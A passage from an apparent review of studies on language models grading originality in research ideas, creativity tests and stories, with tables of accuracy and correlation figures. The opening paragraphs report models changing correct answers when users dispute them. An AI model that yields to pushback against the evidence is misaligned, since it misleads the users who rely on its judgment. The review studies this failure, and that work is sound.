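Side-by-side comparison improved accuracy the most. Kim and Khashabi report a net gain of 24.6%, the difference between the two switching rates. Since about half of the answers were initially right, accuracy would actually rise by about half that, or 12 percentage points. With flat insistence, it would rise by about 9.

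All the break-even points are below 70%, so if a model is right in 70% of the cases that users dispute, every kind of challenge in the table would make it less accurate on average. Real challenges could do more harm, because a user who objects to a wrong answer may propose another wrong one, which never happened in the experiment.

None of this directly tests changes to a grade. The questions had one correct answer each, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. An originality score may be easier to argue up or down because the grader has no correct answer to check it against, but that is a guess. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as a comparison. For example, if the person who proposed lending umbrellas objected to a score of 2, a new prompt could present the idea with the original assessment and the objection, and ask which of those two is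 better supported.

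## Judging the originality of research ideas

Research ideas have no established originality scores to check a grader against, so researchers must first decide whose judgment to count as true. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, used conference reviewers' written comments on each paper's originality. They then varied the grader's prompt and settings, mostly one feature at a time, so their study directly tests what criteria and reasoning contribute.

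### Labels from reviewers' comments

The papers came from ICLR 2026, a later year of the conference that Lu and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted and labelled the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. One reviewer, for example, wrote that a proposed method was "extremely close to NEAT", an existing method. A doctoral student labelled 50 of these passages without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 47.

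A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area. Papers that met the opposite conditions counted as less novel. The human-only set consists of 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The graders read each paper's abstract after Claude had removed experimental results and claims of beating other methods.

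The second set keeps the 154 novel papers but replaces the others with 154 ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea, with no access to the literature and no chance to revise. Sternlicht and colleagues assume each of these ideas is less novel than the highly rated human idea it is paired with.

The six graders were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their training data ends before the submission deadline, so it can't include the reviewers' verdicts. In pointwise grading, they judged whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference. In pairwise grading, they picked the more novel of two ideas from the same research area.

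The reference prompt contains a definition of novelty, a warning against crediting trivial combinations, and an instruction to write out the reasoning before the verdict. Each pointwise verdict is the majority of three replies. Each pairwise verdict combines six replies, three in each order, and an even split counts as a tie.

### Removing the definition of novelty

The table shows the results on the human-only set, in percent. The pointwise figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for novel and less novel ideas. The pairwise figures are accuracy, with a tie counted as half correct.

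| Grader | Pointwise, full criteria | Pointwise, no criteria | Pairwise, full criteria | Pairwise, no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 |

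In pointwise grading, removing the criteria raised Sonnet 4.5 by 10.3 points and lowered GPT-5.2 by 5.9. Someone who tested this change on only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Much of the variation in the pointwise columns comes from how strict the graders were. The F1 scores for the two classes imply that, with the full criteria, GPT-5.4 accepted 69 of the 154 novel ideas and 10 of the 145 others. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 55 and 10, and GPT-5.2 accepted 63 and 9. Opus 4.6 was much less strict, accepting 128 and 32. In pairwise grading, where strictness plays no part, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, whereas in pointwise grading it was 14 points behind.

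Removing the criteria probably also changed how strictly the models graded, making Sonnet 4.5 more lenient and GPT-5.2 stricter. The pairwise results support this reading, since they changed by at most 2.6 points without the criteria. Sonnet 4.5's ties did rise, however, from 12.3% of pairs to 27.3%.

### A definition without its warnings

The prompt mattered more when one of the two ideas came from a model. The next table gives pairwise accuracy on those pairs, again counting a tie as half a point. The last two columns are for short prompts that contain no criteria and ask only for the answer.

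| Grader | Full criteria | Definition without warnings | No criteria | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 44.5 | 52.3 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
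| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

The full prompt contains three warnings for the grader: not to count a string of familiar methods as novel unless the combination is highly unusual, not to imagine details that would make an idea novel, and not to assume that a new method is more novel than a new dataset or analysis. Every grader did 5 to 13 points worse when the warnings were removed but the definition was kept.

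Removing both the definition and the warnings did less damage for all six than removing the warnings alone. The definition counts the "non-trivial synthesis" of existing approaches as novelty, which may encourage a grader to credit any combination of known parts. If model-written ideas are often such combinations, as Sternlicht and colleagues suspect, the warnings address the weakness that separates them from human ideas. Removing the warnings made little difference on pairs of human ideas.

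### One sentence about reviewers

The "Which was judged novel?" prompt states that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not. All six graders did better with this prompt than with the full criteria, and Opus 4.6 chose the human idea in every pair. The graders reached these scores without written criteria or a written analysis, though five of the six used their built-in reasoning at high effort.

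Sternlicht and colleagues then deleted the sentence about reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 40.9%, with ties counted as wrong.

This instability doesn't depend on the labels being right. Both prompts presented the same 154 pairs, so a gap of 52.6 points means that GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on at least 81 of them, and the actual number was 86. Wrong labels would change the accuracy figures, but those 86 pairs would still have conflicting verdicts, which can't both be correct. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the changes, because it would push verdicts in both directions, and the totals imply that at most two of the 86 changes favoured the human idea.

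Deleting the sentence lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy on pairs of human ideas by 21 points because the model declared more ties, not because it came to prefer different ideas, as GPT-5.4 did. Its tie rate rose from 11.0% to 35.7%. When it did choose, it was right about 88% of the time with the sentence and 90% without it.

Sternlicht and colleagues do not establish why the sentence matters so much. The sentence may turn the task into predicting which idea resembles a successful conference paper. To rule out writing style as the cause, they had a model rewrite every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The large shifts stayed in the same direction, and GPT-5.4's accuracy without the sentence fell further, to 22.1%. Even without differences in wording, a human idea may still be recognisable because it is more specific.

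Such graders are often used to compare two idea-generating systems, and the choice of prompt also affects these comparisons. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, one grader chose the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs with the reference prompt and in 66.9% with the prompt about reviewers. A developer could therefore report quite different progress from the same ideas, depending on the prompt.

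### Less reasoning

Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. On single human ideas, macro-F1 fell by 6.7 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 6.0 for GPT-5.4.

Most of this was again a change in strictness. Judging from the class-level F1 scores, Opus 4.6 accepted 105 of the novel ideas at low effort, down from 128, and 29 of the others, down from 32. GPT-5.4 accepted 87 of the novel ideas, up from 69, and 13 of the others, up from 10. Less reasoning made Opus 4.6 stricter, which moved it away from a sensible threshold, and made GPT-5.4 more lenient, which moved it toward one. In pairwise grading, counting a tie as half correct, low effort never changed accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

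*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested whether open-weight models judge the originality of research ideas better when prompted to reason step by step. The prompting helped models without built-in reasoning only marginally and had inconsistent effects on those with it.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict the human novelty score from a model's internal activity. Its macro-F1, averaged over nine models, was 20.0 using activity from the start of the reasoning and 22.3 using activity from the end. The reasoning seems to have added a little information about novelty, but most of what the classifier could use was there before the model wrote any analysis.

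### Whether graders lack knowledge of earlier work

A grader may misjudge originality because it doesn't know what others have already done. If so, giving it the relevant papers (retrieval) should help. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the grader five abstracts for each idea, found using search queries that a model wrote about the idea's main contributions. They excluded papers from after 1 March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, to keep the search from returning an early version of the paper under review. This also excluded the most recent competing work, which reviewers could have known about.

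With ties given half credit, retrieval added 10.7 points for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on pairs that included a generated idea, but it had no clear effect on the other four graders. On single ideas, the changes ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 6.

When GPT-5.4 judged single ideas in the second set, retrieval changed its average accuracy only slightly but changed many individual verdicts. It made 22 correct verdicts wrong and, judging by the totals, corrected 25 wrong ones. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 rejected all 154 generated ideas and 84 of the 154 human ones. With retrieval, it accepted 11 more human ideas but also 8 generated ones.

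Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the cases in which retrieval made the grader's judgment wrong. In some, the grader found each part of an idea in a different paper and dismissed the combination, although the reviewers had praised it. One such idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. In others, the grader accepted a generated idea because none of the five retrieved papers covered all of it. For example, it first called a proposal for learning representations of taste and smell a broad mixture of known components, but reversed that judgment after reading five papers that each covered only a part. The prompt's instruction to judge novelty in relation to the papers provided may have encouraged this.

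A better search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the set with generated ideas, using unlimited paper searches and the highest reasoning effort. This was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Sternlicht and colleagues did not report GPT-5.6 Sol's score without searching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. They also tested two systems built to check novelty against the literature, running each on both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The cheapest ordinary prompt beat both systems by 8 to 29 points in every test.

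Given these results, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, although a search that reliably found the decisive paper might do better. Even with the right papers, a grader must decide how much overlap makes an idea unoriginal, and graders can differ on that. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched for earlier work on 415 proposed experiments. Opus labelled 28 of them close variants of existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 115 close variants and 2 more equivalent to existing work. Their kappa was only 0.27, but with such different totals it could not have exceeded about 0.31. GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have flagged about 25 of the 28 experiments that Opus flagged, so the two models disagreed mostly about how much overlap was too much.

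### Objections to the labels

Nobody reviewed most of the generated ideas in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues. A model could occasionally produce a better idea than a highly rated paper, and the benchmark would then mark a correct verdict as wrong. To check for such errors, they asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. They chose 25 of these pairs because Opus 4.6 had failed on them, which made mistaken labels most likely there. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

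This is strong support for those pairs, but it comes from one person, who may have recognised the model's style. Sternlicht and colleagues call it a sanity check and rely mainly on the argument that conflicting verdicts show instability whatever the labels are. They also warn that the assumption is weaker for ideas from newer models. Some graders fell below chance on those ideas, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the graders.

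Another objection is that graders read only an abstract, while reviewers read the whole paper. The doctoral student who checked the reviewers' comments also looked for this problem, and found that only one of the 47 comments Claude had labelled correctly concerned something missing from the abstract.

A harder problem is that the conference had accepted all the novel papers and rejected all the others, so a grader could do well on the human-only set by recognising good papers, without judging originality.

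### How quality gets into novelty scores

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) reports the same problem in reviewers' numerical scores. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately, though each rating also covered significance. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each rating, keeping only papers on which reviewers agreed. Predicting acceptance from a paper's group alone was correct for 93.5% of papers grouped by technical novelty and 97.0% of those grouped by empirical novelty.

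They then tested several automatic measures against these scores. Only RAG-Novelty correlated strongly, at 0.69 with technical novelty. In this method, a language model rates a paper after receiving information about similar earlier ones. When Liu and Zhai replaced that information with summaries retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The grader had evidently judged the paper from the paper's title and abstract rather than by comparing it with earlier work.

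Liu and Zhai also report that the correlation disappeared among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence, because nearly all the accepted papers were in the high-novelty group, and a narrow range tends to lower any correlation.

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used the same two ratings as the standard for 1,381 research ideas. They kept papers whose reviewers' ratings differed by at most one point, averaged the ratings and converted the result to a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven graders received a summary of each idea, a rubric describing the five scores, and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers.

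The best grader, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2%, while choosing scores at random would give about 18.5% on the same test set. The lowest average error of any grader was 0.93 points, while giving every idea a 3 would have produced an error of 0.86. This was partly because the graders gave mostly 3s and 4s. They may still have had some ability to rank ideas within that narrow range, but a correlation would be needed to show it. When Schopf and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the best macro-F1 was 17.1%.

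The graders' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the points that human justifications made about what was already known, and 86% of the points they made about what was new. Schopf and Färber conclude that models can produce plausible reasons but fail to turn them into accurate scores.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5 also made many points that the human justifications lacked, and a long list is more likely to include the right ones. Two reviewers can also agree on what is new about an idea but disagree about whether it deserves a 2 or a 4. Step-by-step reasoning produces the list of points, but the grader still has to decide how much each one matters.

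### When experts judge directly

Asking experts to judge originality avoids some of the confusion between originality and acceptance. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had two experts and two graders choose the less obvious research question in 50 pairs. One question in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was the best of five that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background papers. The experts did not know which was which.

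| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Overall, the graders preferred GPT-5.5's questions, while the experts preferred the published ones. Choosing the best of five gave GPT-5.5 an advantage, but the experts judged the same selected questions. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs, so there was no single human standard for a grader to match.

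The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow variations on a background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore added a rubric dimension called source-boundedness, which measures how closely a question sticks to one source. On this dimension, both graders favoured the published questions, in 82% and 90% of pairs. Their choices matched Expert 1's view of the less obvious question in 72% and 76% of pairs, up from 22% and 28% when they judged obviousness directly.

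Much of that improvement comes from a general preference for the published questions. Someone who always chose the published question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of pairs and Expert 2 in 56%. The graders matched Expert 2 in only 46% and 50% of pairs. So the new dimension corrected which set of questions the graders generally preferred, but there is little evidence that it helped them identify which questions the experts found obvious.

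Smaller comparisons have had more favourable results. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), excluding ties, GPT-5.1 matched 43 of 60 human choices about which proposal was more original. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas on two kinds of novelty. On "global novelty", agreement among the students was 0.143, while the grader's scores correlated with the students' average rating at 0.504.

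A grader can agree with people's average rating more than people agree with one another, because the average is less noisy than any one person's ratings. If two students' ratings typically correlate at 0.143, the average of three students' ratings would correlate at only about 0.58 with a perfect measure of what their ratings have in common. The grader came close to that limit, although 20 ideas are too few to be sure.

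### Matching what reviewers wrote

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*NovBench*, 2026) compared written assessments instead of scores. They collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference, and used models to extract the authors' claims of novelty and the reviewers' comments on them. Nineteen models then wrote assessments from the authors' claims.

GPT-4o, one of the better general-purpose models, covered only 23% of the points reviewers had made about novelty. Giving models retrieved material lowered this figure for most of them. It also lowered most models' scores for relevance, which measures how fully an assessment reflects the authors' claims. Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved material distracted the models from the paper.

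A high relevance score may reflect good summarising rather than good judgment. Human reviewers, who don't usually repeat an author's claims, scored 2.79, while GPT-4o scored 3.70 without retrieval. The papers also came mostly from accepted submissions, so few were clearly unoriginal.

### Changing the earlier work instead of labelling the idea

Liu and Zhai's main test needs no human labels. If someone adds a copy of a paper to the collection of earlier work, that paper should become less novel. For a paper P, a collection C and a novelty score s, this means

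s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

The score should also fall when the collection gains either a paraphrase of the paper or other papers that already contain some of its claims. It should rise when the collection comes from an unrelated field. Liu and Zhai tested such changes on papers from ten areas of AI research. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four measures responded correctly. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

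| Change to the earlier work | Distance to nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist's novelty check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy added | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Paraphrase added | 99 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| A quarter of the claims added | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Replaced by another field | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 |

The first measure converts papers to lists of numbers and finds the closest earlier one, without using a language model as a judge. It was the best at detecting copies but did worse when the claims were spread over several papers. NovaScore uses a language model to break a paper into claims and checks each against earlier work. RAG-Novelty, which had agreed best with the reviewers, usually failed to detect an exact copy. This is strong evidence that a grader can agree with reviewers' novelty scores without judging novelty.

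Passing these tests doesn't prove that a measure can judge originality. A measure could detect every copy and still fail to distinguish an important new idea from a trivial change, and Liu and Zhai present the tests as necessary rather than sufficient. Some of the papers may also have been in the language models' training data, and no change to the collection can undo that.

OpenNovelty, a system that writes an assessment and cites the earlier papers that support it, was much better at recognising overlap. On 100 papers from two research areas, it traced every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were spread over several papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers whose collections Liu and Zhai had left unchanged. It outputs a list of matches rather than a score, so a reader still has to decide how much overlap makes an idea unoriginal.

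## Judging originality in creativity tests and stories

Psychologists who study creativity can measure originality more simply than by comparing an idea with a whole research literature. They ask many people the same question and count how many give each answer. In the Alternative Uses Task, for example, people name unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes the traditional measure, in which an idea counts as more original when a smaller share of participants think of it.

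Researchers can also ask raters how original each answer seems, usually on a five-point scale. A language model that rates answers this way must judge originality itself, whereas counting only requires it to decide whether two answers express the same idea.

### Counting people who had the same idea

"Hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" are one idea in different words, so someone has to sort the answers into groups before counting them. Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSERAG*, automated this work with a system also called MuseScorer:

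1. For each new answer, the system searches the existing groups and finds up to ten with the most similar meaning.
2. A language model decides whether the answer is "a very obviously rephrased version" of the idea in one of those groups.
3. If so, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. After the last answer, the system counts the participants in each group. An idea earns 3 points if at most 1% of participants had it, 2 points for up to 3%, 1 point for up to 10%, and nothing if it is more common. A person's score for an object is the average over their ideas.

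An early version put every group in the prompt, which became too long at about 150 groups. The search solves that problem, but it can't sort answers on its own, because two answers with similar wording may describe different uses.

In this invented example, 200 people name uses for a brick, and one of them gives four answers.

| Answer | People in the group | Share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold papers down | 60 | 30% | 0 |
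| Bookend | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Heat it and warm a bed | 5 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Crush it for red pigment | 1 | 0.5% | 3 |

This person's score is 6 / 4, or 1.5. If the model failed to group "hold papers down" with the other paperweight answers, that answer would form its own group and earn 3 points, raising the score to 2.25.

If another participant gives the same idea, its rarity score can only fall or stay the same, provided the model recognises the match. RAG-Novelty usually failed a similar test with copied papers. But rarity depends on who is in the pool, and it doesn't measure merit. Using a brick as a telephone may be unique but useless. In four other sets of answers, Bangash and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 to 0.77 between people's rarity scores and human ratings of their creativity or originality.

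### Agreement with human sorting

Bangash and colleagues tested the system on 5,703 ideas from 109 people. Two trained assistants had already sorted the ideas, one into about 400 groups per object and the other into about 231. The table compares their work with Llama 3.3's. Agreement on groups is 1 when two sortings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Comparison | Agreement on groups | Correlation of people's originality scores |
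|---|---|---|
| The two assistants | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama and the first assistant | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The same, with a reason requested | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Llama and the second assistant | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| The same, with a reason requested | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Llama's groups matched the assistants' groups less well than the assistants' groups matched each other. But its originality scores agreed with each assistant's scores at least about as well as the assistants' scores agreed with each other. Each participant gave about 52 answers, which allowed many sorting errors to average out. The figure of 0.88 is probably a little high, because Bangash and colleagues picked this model and prompt after comparing several on the same data.

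The language model did better than standard clustering methods, which group answers by similarity alone. Those methods' agreement with the first assistant's groups never exceeded 0.39, and the correlation of scores never exceeded 0.73.

In the comparison of prompts, asking for reasons helped little. It improved Llama's correlation with one assistant but not the other, and it slightly lowered both correlations for a smaller model, Phi-4. Bangash and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting, but they had the model give the group number before a one-sentence reason, so only the request could have affected the sorting, not the reason itself. When asked for reasons, Llama produced 465 groups per object instead of 368.

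### Asking for a rating

Kern, Wu and Chao (2024), in *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach*, asked GPT-4 to rate answers to a Japanese version of the task from 1 to 100. To produce the human scores, 64 people repeatedly chose the more novel of two uses for the same object, and a chess-style rating system converted their choices into scores. Other comparisons covered feasibility. The table gives the average rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human scores.

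| Prompt | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, three qualities, explanation first | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| One answer, one quality, explanation first | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 20 answers, explanations first | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 20 answers, explanations first, 10 scored examples | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 20 answers, ratings only | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 20 answers, ratings only, 10 scored examples | 0.52 | 0.68 |

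With 20 answers and no examples, explaining before scoring raised the correlation for novelty by 0.26, which means the model got better at telling more novel answers from less novel ones. The correlation also rose by between 0.21 and 0.53 for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But explanations lowered the correlation for feasibility in all four models. Kern and colleagues suggest that explaining may have made the models focus on a few obstacles.

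Asking for 20 bare numbers worked well for feasibility, so the model losing track of which number belongs to which answer can't fully explain its weaker originality ratings. The prompt that requested explanations also told the model to compare each idea with other unconventional uses. Some of the gain may come from that instruction, although GPT-4 often ignored it when rating a list.

The gain also depends on the prompt used for comparison, since explaining first improved on a weak prompt but did not generally beat a good short one. Organisciak, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Semantic Distance*, had already used GPT-4 with a minimal prompt that requested no explanation. On four sets of English answers, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.64. With explanations, Kern and colleagues obtained 0.55, 0.47, 0.50 and 0.63 on the same sets, higher only on the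 first.

Rating 20 answers together instead of one at a time raised the model's correlation with the human standard for novelty from 0.55 to 0.64. A list lets the model compare each answer with a small set of other people's ideas, which is useful if originality means being different from them. The human standard was also built from comparisons, so this test may favour prompts that let the model compare answers.

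Ten scored examples helped GPT-4 use the rating scale more as people did, but did not help it rank the ideas. When it also explained its ratings, the examples made the overall distribution of its ratings much more like the human one, while the correlation for novelty barely changed.

### Three scored examples

Examples helped more in Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, which used solutions to practical problems such as traffic congestion. At least three people with engineering training rated each solution's originality, and the researchers combined their ratings into a reference score. Without examples, the ratings from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini correlated with that score at 0.60 and 0.67. Adding three examples, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.76.

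The examples may have helped more here because the prompts contained no long list of other answers. In the Japanese test, too, examples improved the novelty ranking only when the model gave no explanations and its correlation was low without them.

Laverghetta and colleagues gave the same task to 72 people with science or engineering degrees. The participants' ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them, so the models did better than these people even without examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the people because each of them rated only about 13 solutions and the researchers pooled the ratings. Differences in strictness between raters lower a pooled correlation even if every rater ranks the solutions well. This doesn't affect a model's correlation, because all its ratings come from a single rater.

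Examples made the originality scores more accurate but also increased the halo effect. The models also rated how clever, uncommon and remote from everyday ideas each solution was. With examples, the correlations between these ratings and originality rose as high as 0.99, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 among the human ratings, so the other three ratings added almost nothing to the originality score.

### Training on human ratings

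Organisciak and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on 27,217 answers with human ratings. The resulting grader, OCSAI, had correlations of up to 0.81 with human raters, according to *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026). An older method, which measures how far an answer's meaning is from the object's, had a correlation of 0.20.

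Later versions have done less well on unfamiliar data. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, collected about 50,000 answers from eight German studies. Scores from a newer OCSAI, built on GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.66 with the average human rating. GPT-4 reached 0.55 with a prompt that defined creativity but included no examples. CLAUS, a smaller model trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages, reached only 0.46. Training probably explains OCSAI's lead over GPT-4, since GPT-4o mini is not obviously a stronger model. But training doesn't guarantee a better grader, since CLAUS was also trained and did worse than GPT-4.

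Disagreement among human raters limits these correlations. If R is the reliability of the average human rating, even a perfect grader's correlation with that average is at most about √R. The lowest and highest reliabilities that Saretzki and colleagues highlight, both for three raters, are 0.786 and 0.902, which give limits of 0.89 and 0.95. Human disagreement therefore explains only a small part of OCSAI's shortfall.

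A single human rater would also fall short of that limit. The expected correlation between one more human rater and the average of three is

R / √(3 − 2R)

or about 0.66 in the less reliable study and 0.82 in the more reliable one. By this estimate, OCSAI is roughly comparable to the less reliable human raters, and prompted GPT-4 is somewhat worse.

Saretzki and colleagues' own comparison is more favourable to the models. In the five studies with at least three human raters, they correlated each rater's scores with the panel's total. OCSAI averaged 0.80, while GPT-4 and the human raters each averaged 0.74. But OCSAI's correlation with the average human rating did not exceed 0.79 in any study, so the panel total probably included each rater's own scores, which would raise all these figures. Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a model could replace a single rater but not necessarily a panel.

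*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* points out that even a high correlation wouldn't make the two kinds of score interchangeable. The review uses a correlation of 0.70 as a rule of thumb for research on groups, but says that judgments about individuals need further evidence, such as the size of the errors for each person.

### When detail passes for originality

Domanti and colleagues found that trained and prompted language-model graders can both mistake detail for originality. They used 4,813 Italian answers about shoes and forks, from 81 students and 81 separate ChatGPT-4o sessions. Two trained people rated the answers with a reliability of 0.93. OCSAI's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.59 on the students' answers but only 0.28 on the whole set. The human ratings were heavily concentrated around 2 out of 5, which can lower a correlation, but the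 graders also differed in how they treated ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT tended to elaborate on its answers. For example, it might follow "Portable Zen Garden" with instructions to fill the shoe with sand and make a tiny rake from toothpicks. Domanti and colleagues therefore cut each answer down to its core idea and had the graders rescore the shortened versions. The paper gives separate scores for more and less creative students, and the students' figures below are simple averages of the two.

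| Grader | Students, full answer | ChatGPT, full answer | Students, core idea | ChatGPT, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.04 | 1.99 | not rated | not rated |
| OCSAI | 2.66 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| CLAUS | 3.03 | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.49 | 2.41 | 2.06 |

The average score GPT-4o gave ChatGPT's answers fell by 1.43 points when the detail was removed. GPT-4o had received the same instructions as the human raters, so sharing their definition of originality did not stop detail from affecting its scores.

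Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine answers disappeared once answers were shortened, because the more creative students then scored higher than ChatGPT (only marginally, for OCSAI). But they had split the students into halves using each grader's own scores, which favours the top half in any such comparison. When both halves count equally, OCSAI still scored ChatGPT's ideas higher. Shortening an answer may also remove what made it original, and no human rated the shortened versions.

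### Originality while solving a problem

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that try to solve problems in a text-based game. In one problem, an agent has to deal with a beehive and might burn a newspaper to calm the bees with smoke. If an attempt doesn't immediately succeed, an LLM grader scores it for originality, elaboration and groundedness. Originality is how far the action departs from an object's normal use, elaboration is how fully the agent works out the mechanism, and groundedness is whether the agent's reasoning justifies the action.

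Park and colleagues compared the grader with two human annotators on 296 attempts.

| Quality | Correlation with humans | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.41 | 77% |
| Elaboration | 0.62 | 86% |
| Groundedness | 0.64 | 90% |

A grader can look for elaboration and groundedness in the agent's written reasoning, but judging originality also requires knowledge of what people normally do with the object. This may explain the gap, but so may disagreement between the annotators. Park and colleagues do not report how well the two annotators agreed. They compare their overall pairwise agreement of 84% with human agreement in an earlier study of different material. That comparison can't show whether originality was harder for the model than for people.

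### Stories

Early results for fiction were poor. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) adapted a standard creativity test to short stories and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 apply it. None of the models' assessments correlated positively with those of experts.

Later findings are more varied. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that models' ratings correlate highly with human judgments for ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. In one study it covers, on psychological depth, the human raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, while the correlation between models and humans averaged 0.51 and reached 0.68 for empathy. These are different statistics, but the human raters agreed well enough that disagreement among them probably doesn't explain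 all of the models' shortfall.

Human agreement is less clear in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, which compares 100 stories by people with 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 115 participants included researchers, students and people outside universities, and each story received only about 2.2 ratings. They rated originality almost equally, averaging 3.13 for the human stories and 3.18 for the AI stories. The grader, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and the AI stories 5.00.

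On the human stories, the grader's rank correlation with the participants was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had few ratings and there is no figure for agreement among the participants, so some of this weakness may come from noisy human scores. But that noise can't explain why the grader gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for originality. The film-plot grader that Lu and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and almost never gave a 4.

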